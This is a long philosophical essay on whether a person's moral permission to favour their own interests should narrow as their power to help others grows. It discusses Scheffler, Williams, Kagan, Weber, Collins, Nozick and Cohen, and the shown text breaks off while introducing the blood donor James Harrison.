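# Arguments that personal prerogatives should not shrink as capabilities grow

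## What is a personal prerogative, and why might it shrink as capability grows?

A personal prerogative, or agent-centred prerogative, is a moral permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. It allows someone to spend a free evening at home even if a shift at the food bank would do more good. Most people take this for granted. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the permission exists, how far it extends and what justifies it, and these questions are harder when the person has unusual power to help. A surgeon, a billionaire or a finance minister may be able to do more for others in one evening than most people can in a year.

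In this debate, capability means how much a person can change the lives of others through talent, wealth, position or tools. Critics hold that people who can do more good have less freedom to please themselves. Defenders answer that this freedom rests on a person's integrity, on self-ownership, or on the separateness of one life from another, and that none of these varies with capability.

### Act-consequentialism and its demands

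Philosophers developed the idea of a prerogative in response to act-consequentialism. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) describes act-consequentialist theories as having two parts. They rank overall states of affairs from best to worst, in an order that doesn't depend on who is judging, and they require each agent always to bring about the highest-ranked state they can. Classical utilitarianism, for example, ranks states of affairs by the total satisfaction they contain. Other act-consequentialist theories use different rankings but share the requirement to produce the best available state, and critics object to that requirement.

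The phrase "in a position to produce" makes a person's duties depend on their capability. Two people under the same instruction can have very different duties because one can produce more than the other.

Critics object that the instruction to do the most good is too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of spending an evening watching television, which the instruction makes wrong if the viewer could do more good by volunteering at a food bank. Volunteering there is also wrong if the person could do still more good by delivering medical aid in Africa. The instruction also requires a well-off person to keep giving to famine relief as long as each gift helps the recipients more than it harms the giver, which may be until the giver is as badly off as they are. It requires a person to die if that would save just two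 others. It therefore leaves no room for acts that are admirable but optional, which philosophers call supererogatory.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, who gave the complaint its most influential early form, traced the trouble to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) reports that critics often use this doctrine to explain why consequentialism can be such a burden on a person's life, though the paper proposes a different link between the two. On the usual account, the burden should be heaviest on the powerful, because there are more things they could have prevented but didn't.

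Some consequentialists accept all this but deny that it counts against their theory. They hold that if people fall short of the standard, the fault lies with the people. Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond also supports a demanding standard. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer sees no morally significant difference between the pond and a famine appeal. But the case doesn't show that people must always do the most good they can. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that would take a starting case in which a bystander clearly had to give up both legs to save the child, and it is not clear that anyone has to do that.

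### Scheffler's rule

Scheffler keeps the impartial ranking of outcomes but rejects the requirement that everyone always bring about the best one. On his view, an agent may always do what is best, and someone who gives up everything for strangers acts permissibly and admirably. But when the best outcome would demand too great a sacrifice from the agent, the agent may settle for a worse one, within limits.

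Two quantities set the limits. The sacrifice is what the agent would lose by doing what is impartially best. The shortfall is how much worse, impartially judged, the agent's own choice is than the best available. Scheffler lets agents give their own interests a certain proportionately greater weight than those of others, and if M stands for that weight, the rule is that an agent may make a choice when

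shortfall ≤ M × sacrifice.

If M is zero, no shortfall is permissible, and the view reduces to act-consequentialism. Scheffler does not give a value for M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "up to ten times more" as an illustration, and ten makes the arithmetic easy.

Suppose someone has a free evening, and staying at home is worth 5 units of well-being to her and nothing to anybody else. If she went out and helped, others would gain 40 and she would lose her 5, so the shortfall from staying in is 35. That is less than ten times her sacrifice, which is 50, so she may stay at home even though she would do more good by going.

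A specialist faces the same choice, but her help would be worth 4,000. She enjoys an evening at home exactly as much as the other woman does, so her sacrifice is again 5 and her limit again 50. Her shortfall is 3,995, which exceeds that limit, so she must help.

(A small wrinkle: because the impartial total already counts the agent's own 5 units once, the break-even point under this formula is 55 units for others. The encyclopedia's reading, that one unit for oneself may outweigh up to ten for others, would put it at 50. Nothing in the dispute turns on the difference.)

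The short formula leaves out one of Scheffler's conditions, that a choice must pass the test against every better option open to the agent, not only the best one. Suppose the first woman could phone a lonely friend from her sofa, at a sacrifice of 1 unit to herself and a benefit of 30 to the friend. An evening at home without the call still passes against the evening of helping, but it fails against an evening at home with the call, because the shortfall is 29 and the limit is 10. So she may stay in, but she must make the call. The rule protects people from heavy burdens but does not excuse them from doing a large good that requires little sacrifice.

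An agent's "interests" also include concern for other people. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, prefers to call Scheffler's proposal a morality of personal concerns, because it covers whatever the agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being, even when promoting it reduces the overall good. A father who spends his savings on his daughter's music lessons is using the prerogative as much as a man who buys himself a boat.

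Scheffler also considers and rejects a simpler design, which would let people do as they liked within a protected zone, for instance half of their time, and require them to produce the best outcomes the rest of the time. He finds this too weak, because it splits a person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and too strong, because it would permit anything in the protected zone, including torture. Neither objection concerns capability. Under the rejected design, a specialist would keep as many free evenings as anyone else. The design Scheffler adopted measures latitude against what is at stake for others, so a person's latitude can depend on their capability.

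### Weight, range and cap

People who say a prerogative should or should not shrink may mean any of three changes, and the arguments for and against differ a good deal from one change to another.

The most radical proposal is that the prerogative could lose weight, so that M falls as capability rises, from 10 to 4, say, for a person of great gifts. Oddly, her capability would then count against her even in small matters where she can't use it. Suppose the specialist's skill is useless one night, and she faces the ordinary choice between 5 for herself and 40 for others. Her shortfall is 35 and her limit is now only 20 (4 × 5), so she must go out. Her neighbour, facing the same choice with a limit of 50 (10 × 5), may stay in.

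A prerogative could narrow in range, meaning that it permits a given agent fewer self-favouring choices. This happened to the specialist in the original example. Her weight was always 10, the same as everyone's, but she could not keep an evening that the first woman could. The rule implies that an agent whose help is worth B to others may keep a pursuit for herself only when it is worth at least B ÷ (M + 1) to her. With M at 10, the first woman may keep any evening worth about 3.6 units or more to her, while the specialist's evening must be worth at least about 364.

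A strict act-consequentialist who could do 40 units of good would be free to keep an evening worth 40 to her. The specialist has a tenfold prerogative, yet her evening must be worth nine times as much to her before she may keep it. Scheffler objects to consequentialism because it makes people attend to their own projects in strict proportion to the impartial value of doing so. His rule lowers the threshold by the same large factor for everyone, but the threshold still rises in proportion to the good a person could do for others.

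An impact cap, by contrast, is a fixed limit on how much others may lose through an agent's self-favouring choice, whatever the agent would have to sacrifice. Suppose the specialist would now lose 500 units by helping, perhaps her marriage or her health. Her shortfall is 3,500 and her limit 5,000, so by Scheffler's rule she may refuse. A cap of 1,000 would require her to help. The cap is the same for everyone, but it never constrains a person whose choices can't cause others losses above 1,000, which raises a question of fairness that has its own literature.

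A defender needs to specify whether she is resisting a reduction in the weight people may give their own interests or a narrowing of the range of choices this weight permits. A critic can accept that the weight should be the same for everyone, because it follows arithmetically from an equal weight that the range narrows as capability grows. To secure the specialist's evening by adjusting the weight, M would have to rise to 799, and it would have to rise again whenever she got better at her job. A defender who wants the range to hold steady needs a limit that depends only on what is at stake for the agent.

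Scheffler leaves room for such a limit without endorsing one. In a note to his rule, he says a full account would have to address how large the weight is and whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however high the stakes for others. If there are such sacrifices, then above a certain level of sacrifice the formula stops applying and the size of the shortfall is irrelevant. Scheffler remarks that these issues are not neat or simple, and that hardly anyone can avoid them except egoists and consequentialists.

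The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys some possibilities that later writers have proposed. One is that the weight rises with the size of the loss. An agent might have to accept a headache if others would gain five times what she loses, yet be free to keep her legs or her life until the gain to others reached twenty or thirty times her loss. Some losses might never be required, so that perhaps nobody has to accept being tortured to death, even to save many lives. Such proposals protect the powerful against the gravest losses in the same way as everyone else, but they don't protect the specialist's quiet evening. If the weight is lowest for small losses, her evening is less secure than it was under a flat weight of ten.

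That would be tolerable for a single evening, but people who can do a lot of good one day can usually do it the next day as well. After a year of going out every night, the specialist has given up 1,825 units and others have gained 1,460,000. The ratio is the same as on the first night, so a rule based only on ratios will never release her. The encyclopedia describes two solutions. One is a ceiling on the total sacrifice a person must make in a lifetime. This would release her eventually, but it implies that someone who has reached the ceiling need not spend one more dollar to save a drowning child. The other is to let the weight grow with the sum of what a person has already given up, so that a long record of sacrifice makes the next demand easier to decline. By the same reasoning, a person who has wrongly favoured herself for decades might have to help when others would gain nine times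 what she loses, even though someone else could refuse.

### Latitude as a product of limited power

So far, the narrowing of prerogatives has looked like a by-product of a formula. A more direct argument for it is that ordinary latitude was only ever appropriate for people who could not do very much.

John Stuart Mill, the Victorian utilitarian, comes close to saying so. Scheffler quotes his remark that people "(except one in a thousand)" have the power to be public benefactors only on exceptional occasions, and that the rest of the time they need attend only to the happiness of a few. Mill goes on to say that only those whose actions affect society at large need to concern themselves habitually with the public good. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, adds that people know their own wants best and have the most opportunity to satisfy them, and that most people exert themselves more fully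 out of self-interest than out of benevolence.

Scheffler distinguishes this sort of latitude from his own. Mill and Sidgwick hold that people usually do the most good by looking after themselves and those near them, but they don't permit anyone to do less than the best. In the formula, M remains at zero, and the agent stays at home because her help would be worth less to others than her evening is to her. Once her help is worth more, she has to go. Mill's latitude therefore disappears by design as capability rises, and it does so abruptly. It may also have disappeared for many more people than one in a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a well-off person today can hardly doubt that $1,000 given to a food agency will do more for the people it saves from starvation than it would do for the donor's family.

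A windfall can move a person out of Mill's 999 almost overnight, and the neighbours' reaction is a rough guide to what people expect of the newly capable. *From benefactor to outsider* (Sekaja, Mabitsela-Siwela and van der Merwe, 2026) examines ten episodes of *I Blew It*, a South African documentary series about people who came into large sums and lost them. The ten recipients, all men, got their money from road-accident payouts, sport, entertainment, insurance or business. Relatives and neighbours expected a share and treated sharing as a moral duty. One man withdrew R100,000 to buy food for hungry households he knew from running a small shop, and paid four people to cook and deliver it. Another gave each of his brothers R30,000, and neither he nor they expected repayment. Recipients who refused to give, or gave grudgingly, risked a reputation for selfishness. When the money ran out, the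 same neighbours laughed at the men or avoided them.

This supports the critics up to a point. The men's neighbours thought they had new duties simply because they now had the means. But the neighbours did not want them to live plainly. They admired the cars and the parties, and Sekaja and colleagues count keeping up an affluent lifestyle among the things communities expected. The neighbours wanted a share of the good fortune, not for the men to do the most good with it. The material is also slanted towards the finding, because the researchers picked ten of 78 episodes for their clear accounts of changed standing and communal expectation, and the programme's editors had already shaped the stories for drama. Nor do these expectations establish an obligation, and the researchers themselves advise that recipients should learn to see refusal as stewardship of the money rather than as a moral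 failure.

Unlike Mill's point about the rare person in a thousand, Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies to everyone. Parfit holds that common-sense morality works best in small communities. There, anyone who does great good or great harm must do it to particular neighbours, who will notice and be grateful or resentful, so it is a fair rule of thumb that a person has done no harm if nobody has a complaint against them. Most people lived in such communities until the twentieth century. Now each person can have real though tiny effects on thousands or millions of others, and the rule fails because small harms can add up to a great harm even when no single victim would bother to complain.

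He illustrates this with commuters in a congested city. A man who drives to work when he could take the bus saves himself some time but delays a hundred others by twenty seconds each, or a thousand others by two seconds each. Either way, the others lose 2,000 seconds in total, more than half an hour. Most people would call the individual delays trivial and drive, and when most people drive, everyone is late every day.

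Parfit's remedy is to count the total effect, or to ask what the drivers do together. This makes the shortfall larger than it seemed but doesn't change the weight, and it may not change the verdict. If every second of delay matters equally, a driver with a tenfold prerogative may take the car as long as it saves him a little over three minutes, so a whole city of drivers could stay within their prerogatives and still make one another late. A critic could take that as a reason to reduce the weight when many people's small liberties add up. Parfit makes the more modest point that people should stop treating their effects on large numbers of strangers as nothing. If he is right, people have been overestimating what their prerogatives permit because they left out most of their effects.

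Scheffler, who had defended the prerogative, came to a related worry. His lecture *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (1995) describes the division of duties that most people live by, in which everyone owes strangers a few things, chiefly not to mistreat them and to give limited help in certain contexts, and owes family, friends and fellow members of a group a great deal more. He thinks our ideas about responsibility are very unstable, and that the conflict between economic and technological integration and a resurgence of communal loyalties makes them more so. *Individual Responsibility in a Global Age* (Scheffler, 1995) extends the worry to the idea of the responsible individual. In it he cites Onora O'Neill's observation that economic chains of cause and effect have become so complex that only people who are isolated and self-sufficient can know that they play no part in unjustifiable deaths.

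Part of Scheffler's explanation is how people experience acting. They experience their acts as more fully their own than their omissions, and likewise for near effects over distant ones and for what they do alone over what they do as part of a group. A conception of responsibility based on this experience suits people with limited reach, because it limits what they must answer for enough to leave them time for their own lives. As their reach grows, more of their effects are distant or result from omissions or group action, and people experience these as less fully their own.

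*Individual agency and responsibility in mitigating climate change* accepts that agency feels this way but denies that the feeling can justify a restrictive view of responsibility, because individuals do have causal powers at the global level and can properly be held responsible for the harm their actions cause. This conclusion is about harm, though, so it counts against the driver and the polluter but not against a person who harms no one by staying at home.

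The history also doesn't establish the conclusion that critics draw from it. Even if people came to believe in generous personal latitude when hardly anyone could help or hurt a stranger, the belief might still be true. Its origin discredits it only if people's limited reach was what justified the latitude. Mill did justify it that way, so the latitude he allows ends once a person has the power to affect strangers. Scheffler grounds his prerogative in the fact that people care about their lives from their own point of view, out of proportion to any impartial ranking. It is therefore meant to hold whether or not looking after one's own projects is an efficient way of doing good. A surgeon's attachment to her evenings is as natural in that sense as anyone's. To use the history against her, a critic would have to show that the moral importance of such attachments also depends on how little the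 person can do for others.

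## Do integrity and personal projects depend on how much a person can do?

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams based his case for personal projects on two stories about men with hardly any power.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job will then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

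Jim, on a botanical expedition, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to kill one of the villagers himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty.

A utilitarian will think it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George. He supposes the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but denies that anyone could find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

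### Williams's premises

Williams's argument starts from negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Consequentialists have to accept this because they place ultimate value on states of affairs, and it makes no difference to a state of affairs whether George or his rival brought it about. The doctrine doesn't mention capability, but it assigns the most responsibility to the people who could have prevented the most.

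Williams then asks what projects a utilitarian agent has. One is the general project of bringing about the best outcome. What this involves at any moment depends on which "causal levers" are within reach, and so on what the agent is capable of. This project would be empty if nobody wanted anything else, so people must also have more basic projects, such as feeding a family, collecting paintings or abolishing chemical weapons. Some of these are what Williams calls commitments, which a person identifies with and takes seriously as what their life is about. His examples include commitments to a person, a cause, a career, one's own genius and the pursuit of danger. An amateur can be as devoted to the cello as a soloist, and how much someone can do for others likewise doesn't affect whether they have a commitment in this sense.

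The conflict arises because the utilitarian counts George's commitment as one satisfaction among all those he can affect. Other people's projects, good and bad, then determine what he must do, with no fixed limit on how much they determine. Williams's complaint is stronger for more capable people, because they can affect more strangers' projects and the utilitarian counts them all. A finance minister who always did what produced the most total satisfaction might hardly ever act on her own convictions.

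The last premise is that it is absurd to expect a man to step aside from a project he has built his life around whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it. Williams calls this an attack on integrity because it would cut the man off from his own actions and the convictions they come from. George's distress is a separate matter. Once George treats it as one more unpleasant experience to be weighed, he has already adopted the utilitarian point of view, from which one man's feelings count for little. This premise doesn't refer to capability either, but it also sets no limit on how much others might lose while George stands by his convictions.

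### George with a war at stake

If George's zealous rival would bring the laboratory's results forward by a month and nobody would ever use them, George's refusal does almost no harm. But suppose the finished weapon would lead an undecided government to go to war, and George is the only candidate who could quietly hold the work back until the crisis had passed. His convictions are the same, and taking the job would violate them just as much as in the first case, yet it is hard to believe that he is still permitted to refuse.

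Scheffler's rule, which permits a choice when the shortfall is no greater than M times the sacrifice, gives the same verdicts. If working on weapons would be a loss of 200 units to George and M is 10, his limit is 2,000. A month's delay falls well under that, and a war far exceeds it. (Williams would object to putting a number on the loss at all.)

The two versions are not a perfect match, because George's own commitment may favor taking the job once war threatens. If he cares most that nobody should suffer a chemical attack, the threat gives him a reason to accept. His integrity is at risk only if he cares about having no part in making such weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about the original story. George surely thinks it would be wrong for anyone to take the job, not merely that he is permitted to turn it down. This makes his case partly one about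 constraints, the moral prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do more good. His case is therefore a poor guide to the position of someone who would just like an evening off. A morality can seem too demanding simply because it forbids people to relax, even though relaxing is seldom anyone's deepest commitment.

Jim's case also suggests that the stakes matter. Jim has power over the villagers' lives only because he happens to be a foreign guest, and he would lose it if the captain withdrew the offer, yet Williams supposes that he should probably use it. Williams lists a hatred of killing among the dispositions that can be people's projects, so he is letting a serious project give way. He doesn't say that this is because of the number of lives at stake. He wonders how far an objection to killing people just is an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that the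 villagers are real and standing there. But the number of lives saved must be part of the reason. If Pedro had been about to shoot only one man, and Jim had been offered the privilege of shooting that man instead, Jim would have had no reason to accept.

Williams came closer to a fixed limit in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), which discusses ground projects, the projects that give a person's life meaning and supply a reason to go on living. Giving up such a project for the impartial good may mean giving up whatever made the person want to live at all, and Williams thinks it can be quite unreasonable to demand that. Stephanie Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020), reads this as something like a hard constraint on impartial moral theories, one that does not depend on what the world needs. On that reading, capability is irrelevant, so a surgeon who lives for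 her family has the same protection as a clerk who lives for his, whatever good either could do by leaving.

Protecting only the projects that give people a reason to live would protect very little of an ordinary life, since few people would lose the will to live if they missed a quiet evening. In 1973, Williams said that how to limit a seemingly boundless obligation to improve the world was a real question that needed some answer, but he set it aside. He also warned that it would be bad faith to suppose that a person's role alone could supply the answer.

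### Is the world to blame?

Under almost any morality, people must give up their projects if things get bad enough. As Scheffler points out, only a complete egoist could hold that they never have to, and other moral views differ mainly over how bad things must get first. Elizabeth Ashford, in *Utilitarianism, Integrity and Partiality* (2000), argues that the conflict between integrity and impartial morality comes from the state of the world, not from impartial morality itself. In a world without weapons laboratories or famines, an impartial morality could allow George to pursue his chemistry.

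If Ashford is right, capability threatens a person's projects only when other people are in need. A brilliant surgeon in a healthy town could do little good by giving up her evenings, so she could keep them on almost any moral view. If an epidemic comes, she loses them, and the epidemic is to blame. This is a fair reply to the charge that impartial morality is inherently hostile to personal life, but the surgeon must still give up her evenings while the epidemic lasts.

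Scheffler restates the integrity objection so that it still holds against this reply. He objects that consequentialists make a project's moral standing depend entirely on its place in an impersonal ranking, although people come to care about their projects without consulting one. In Ashford's better world, George would keep his work only because nobody needed him for anything more important. Scheffler also drops Williams's emphasis on other people's schemes, since consequentialism can require people to give up their projects because of an earthquake just as it can because of a captain with a firing squad.

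One consequentialist answer is to count integrity as a good and promote it along with other goods. Scheffler finds this inadequate as it stands, because people would still have to attend to their projects in strict proportion to the impartial value of doing so. It might even make things worse for capable people. A minister who could end a religious persecution by betraying her principles would have to do so, because thousands of others could then live by theirs.

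### From a point of view to a permission

Scheffler allows that consequentialists may have an answer to the integrity objection, so he also offers a positive argument for the prerogative. In Shelly Kagan's reconstruction, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), the argument begins with the premise that each person has a point of view from which their own projects matter out of proportion to their impersonal weight. An adequate morality must take account of this independence, because it is part of what persons are like. One way to do so is "maximization", which counts the special hardship of abandoning a project when ranking outcomes but still requires the best outcome. Another is "liberation", which releases people from the requirement always to produce the best. Liberation is at least as good a response as maximization, so there is a rationale for including a prerogative, though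 Scheffler does not claim that every acceptable morality must include one.

Nothing in this argument refers to how much a person can do. Everyone has a personal point of view, and there is no reason to think that gifted people have a weaker one. But the choice between the two strategies matters a great deal to them. The surgeon's hardship gets extra weight only under liberation. Under maximization it counts once, at its actual size, and the good she could do far outweighs it.

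Kagan accepts the case for counting the hardship but finds none for the permission. People typically fail to promote the overall good, and the liberation strategy responds by permitting them not to. But an act isn't permissible just because people will do it anyway, and if it were, the same reasoning would lead quickly to egoism. A limited prerogative also doesn't match how people feel, since many care about their own projects far more than any modest multiplier would allow. Kagan asks why morality should mirror the personal point of view only in part, if it ought to mirror it at all.

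Bennett, who accepts the permission, reports that Stephen Darwall made a similar complaint: Scheffler does too little to explain how a morality can "reflect" a fact about people. Bennett suspects that Scheffler sees morality as an expression of attitudes, not a set of truths. On that view, people have some choice about which morality to accept and may choose one that gives them some slack. This would fill the gap Kagan found, but it would not help a defender of equal latitude much, because people could also choose a morality that gives less slack to ministers and billionaires.

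Kagan offers two possible repairs but is not sure either could work. The first is that a general requirement to promote the good would lack the motivational support that a genuine moral requirement needs. Capability doesn't affect this directly, but it might indirectly, because people who would never give up their evenings for a small gain to strangers often do so willingly in an emergency, and capable people can help in more emergencies. The second appeals to the value of commitments and close relationships, which may need some freedom from the impersonal standpoint to exist at all. A surgeon's marriage is worth as much as a clerk's, but if we protect it because of its value, someone will ask how that value compares with the value of the lives she could save.

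None of this supports giving capable people in particular less latitude, because if Scheffler's rationale fails, both the clerk and the surgeon lose their free evenings.

### Choosing a career

So far the defence has relied on what people would lose by doing the most good. Michael Slote and Seana Shiffrin proposed an argument that can apply even when people would lose nothing in the ordinary sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a requirement always to maximise the good would destroy moral autonomy, which is the freedom to choose among a wide range of morally permissible options.

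Suppose a graduate could become a hospital pharmacist or a music teacher. She would be equally happy and equally well paid in either job, but she would do slightly more good as a pharmacist. She would sacrifice nothing by taking the better job, so Scheffler's limit is zero and he must say she has to become a pharmacist. Many people would say the choice is hers, because it is her life. A permission to settle the main course of one's own life would explain why she may choose either job.

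Autonomy, understood as a freedom to choose, also easily explains why common-sense morality lets people give someone else nine units of good when they could have had ten themselves. As Slote observed, that permission is hard to derive from the personal point of view, because people care more about their own good.

This freedom seems to matter more to capable people, if anything. Someone with few qualifications may have three jobs open to her, all about equally valuable to others, so a requirement to do the most good would still let her choose. A prodigy may have forty careers open to her, one of which would do a thousand times more good than any of the rest, and the same requirement would leave her with only that one. A critic might answer that the prodigy could give up thirty of the forty and still have more choice than most people. That answer is reasonable if autonomy means having enough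 options, but not if it means deciding for oneself what one's life will be about.

In the encyclopedia's example, however, the better career benefits others only "a little more". If the permission has a weight, a large enough difference will outweigh it. Suppose losing the choice of career counts as a loss of 30 units, so that with M at 10 the limit is 300. The graduate may teach music as long as pharmacy would do no more than 300 units of extra good. The prodigy could develop a vaccine, which would exceed that limit, and so may not teach music.

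### Doing more good at no extra cost

People often become more capable without their work becoming any harder. Konstantin Weber's *When Enough Is Not Enough*, in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2025), isn't about capability, but it covers this kind of case. He proposes that an act is wrong if some alternative would do more good and be no more burdensome. It is also wrong if a more burdensome alternative has a high enough ratio of

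extra good ÷ extra burden.

Weber describes this as having the same structure as Scheffler's proposal, with the threshold for the ratio playing the role of M. The ratio is 799 for the specialist with her free evening and 7 for the woman who could do less good. With a threshold of 10, each gets the same verdict as under Scheffler's rule, so their verdicts differ even though their burdens are equal.

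When greater capability adds nothing to the burden, the threshold no longer applies. If the specialist learns a technique that lets her treat twice as many patients in the same time and with the same effort, she must not keep using the old one out of habit, even on a night when she had every right to stay at home. Similarly, someone who was free to stay out of a burning building but went in must not save two people instead of three because he dislikes the third, if saving all three would be no harder.

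A person's preferences can affect what morality requires of her. Weber imagines a donor who gives away all her savings, far more than she has to. She would rather fund research into an illness that her mother, a medical researcher, dreamed of eradicating, although a hunger charity would do slightly more good with the money. Giving to the hunger charity would be a little more burdensome for her, and the extra good may be too small to require it. But if her savings were a hundred times larger, the difference in good might also be a hundred times larger, while her attachment to her mother's cause need not be any stronger, so a rich enough donor would have to give to the hunger charity.

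Weber also argues that the threshold should stay constant however much a person has already taken on. Ulla Wessels had suggested a "bulk discount" for people who already carry heavy burdens. Weber thinks this is unnecessary because additional work usually becomes more burdensome anyway. A twenty-first hour of hard work tends to be harder than the first, and if it isn't, he sees no reason to excuse the person from it.

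This could eventually let the specialist keep an evening for herself, since each free evening is likely to be worth more to her as they become rarer. But the value an evening must reach before she can keep it is still about a hundred times higher for her than for the other woman.

### Petrol stations and oil companies

Collins argues that bodies such as governments and large companies can't legitimately complain, on their own behalf, that morality asks too much of them. They would be the clearest examples of agents without a prerogative if capability decided who had one, but her reason has nothing to do with their size. Her examples include an art gallery that might have to give money to poverty relief, a family-owned petrol station that might have to switch to sustainable energy, and a state that might have to extend the vote to foreigners affected by its laws.

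These bodies can have something like personal projects. Collins calls them deep preferences, meaning preferences that an organisation has held for a long time, bases many of its other preferences on and regards as among its most important. She assumes for the sake of argument that Williams and Scheffler are right about individuals, and asks whether their reasons apply to organisations too. Other philosophers say they don't, because organisations aren't conscious. Collins notes that neither Williams nor Scheffler appeals to consciousness, and she bases her own case for treating organisations differently on how their preferences arise. Founders impose on an organisation, from outside, the procedure by which it forms its aims. Parents influence their children heavily, but they can't install such a procedure, and people don't form their convictions by following one. She concludes that individuals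 have fuller agency over their projects than organisations do.

The petrol station has slim margins and little influence, and another would soon replace it if it closed. Yet on Collins's argument it has no better claim to a prerogative than ExxonMobil, which she also discusses. A surgeon who can do far more good than the petrol station still has a prerogative, because she is a different kind of agent from either company.

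Collins also declines to use an argument that relies on capability. Brian Berkey argued that the complaints of an organisation's members would never be in proportion to the good the organisation could do. She replies that this assumes the controversial view that whether a demand is excessive depends on how much good it would achieve. The alternative is an absolute floor below which no obligation may push anyone.

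Her argument is about who has a prerogative and doesn't settle how far it extends. It also rests on a difference of degree, since she concludes only that there is weaker reason to protect an organisation's projects than a person's. If the weight of a person's projects depended on how fully they were an agent, a prince whose tutors had shaped all his convictions might be entitled to a smaller prerogative than a self-made surgeon. That would be odd, but the weight still wouldn't depend on capability.

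### Equal weight and unequal range

A surgeon has a personal point of view, and an interest in choosing her own career, to the same degree as a clerk. If either of these is why a person's own concerns get extra weight, there is no reason to give the surgeon a lower M than the clerk. This supports giving both the same extra weight, provided that the arguments justify any extra weight, which Kagan doubts.

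Even if a more capable person's reasons for staying at home are as good as a less capable person's, it doesn't follow that she may stay at home whenever he may, because the range of a prerogative also depends on what others would lose. Similarly, two people with equally good excuses for missing a meeting need not both be excused if one of them is the only speaker.

Only Williams's argument from ground projects, read as a hard constraint, comes close to keeping the range of a person's prerogative constant. Weber denies that there is any absolute limit to the burdens morality can impose. He imagines a man fixed to a railway track who can save himself only by blowing up a crowded train, and says the man must let the train run him over. This example shows that a constraint against killing can require a person to die. It leaves open whether a duty to help could require this too.

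So there may be a limit of this kind, and it would be the same for everyone. If the specialist lives for her marriage, the limit might let her keep it even when leaving would do 50,000 units of good and Scheffler's rule would require her to leave. It would not protect her evenings. A defender who accepts the limit without exceptions must also let George refuse to work on weapons, if that refusal is what he lives for, even though war will follow. Williams's verdict on Jim suggests that Williams would not have gone that far.

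## Does self-ownership protect the most capable as fully as anyone else?

The hard limit in Williams's argument protects only what a person lives for, while an appeal to ownership would protect much more. If the specialist's evening belongs to her as her coat does, she doesn't have to show that it matters to her, and nobody has to ask how many patients she could have treated.

Self-ownership is the thesis that each person has the same rights over his or her own body and powers that an owner has over property. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick relied on it but discussed it little, and the standard definition comes from a socialist critic, G. A. Cohen. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) says that a self-owner has over himself, as a matter of moral right, every right that a slaveholder has over a slave as a matter of law. The law may stop a slaveholder from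 using his slave to hurt people, but it doesn't oblige him to lend the slave to anyone. Similarly, other people may stop a man from hitting them with his right arm, but they may not put the arm to work without his consent. He owns all of himself, including his skills, so he can claim his talent for basketball without showing that it is part of his innermost self.

### Part-owners and spare eyes

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues against theories of justice that require a society to keep its wealth in some pattern, such as equality. Nozick thinks the core of a property right is the right to decide what happens to a thing, within limits set by other people's rights. A state that redistributes gives each citizen an enforceable claim to a share of what everybody produces. Since people produce it by working, this is in effect a claim on other people's work. Nozick argues that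 taking the results of someone's labour is equivalent to taking hours from him and directing how he spends them. Anyone with a right to do that has a right to decide part of what the worker does, and so partly owns the worker.

Nozick also applies the charge to eyes, where it may seem less strained than when the state takes only a fifth of someone's wages. John Rawls had proposed that a society should arrange its institutions so that the worst-off people do as well as possible. Nozick imagines officials applying this principle to body parts and telling a sighted man that he has had the use of his eyes for years and must now give up one or both. He concedes that such examples sound slightly hysterical.

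Cohen opposed Nozick's politics but found the example forceful, and he turned it into a lottery. Suppose eye transplants were easy, and the state entered everyone with two good eyes in a draw whose losers would each give an eye to a blind person. The leftists Cohen asked didn't readily accept the lottery, even though nobody deserves good eyes and a second eye does less for its owner than a first would do for someone blind.

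On Nozick's view, self-ownership doesn't depend on capability, because rights remove some options before anyone ranks the rest. Under Scheffler's rule, by contrast, a large enough good for others outweighs any sacrifice. If a man has a right to choose between living in New York and living in Massachusetts, and he picks Massachusetts, society can no longer rank the outcomes in which he lives in New York. This holds regardless of how much more good he could do there or how much he would sacrifice by moving. On this view, a surgeon still owns her hands during an epidemic, just as someone still owns a violin after a better violinist moves in next door.

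Eyes are a poor test of ownership, though, because losing one is terrible under almost any theory, as Cohen says in a note. Someone could reject the lottery because they think duties to others begin only after one's own basic needs are met, and that having two eyes is a basic need. That view would protect people's eyes without assuming that they own them. A better test would involve a body part that a person would hardly miss.

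### The man with the golden arm

When a woman with Rh-negative blood carries an Rh-positive baby, her body may make antibodies that attack the baby's red blood cells, which can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or brain damage. An injection called anti-D prevents this, and making it requires plasma from donors with a rare antibody. The Australian donor James Harrison had unusually high levels of it.

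*Vale James Harrison OAM*, a notice from the Australian blood service Lifeblood, reports that Harrison gave blood or plasma 1,173 times between 1954 and 2018 and died on 17 February 2025, aged 88. It credits him with saving 2.4 million babies. Michigan Public (2025) and *In Memoriam* (2025), a notice from the blood-banking association AABB, give the same figures, though AABB says more cautiously that he helped to "protect" that many babies.

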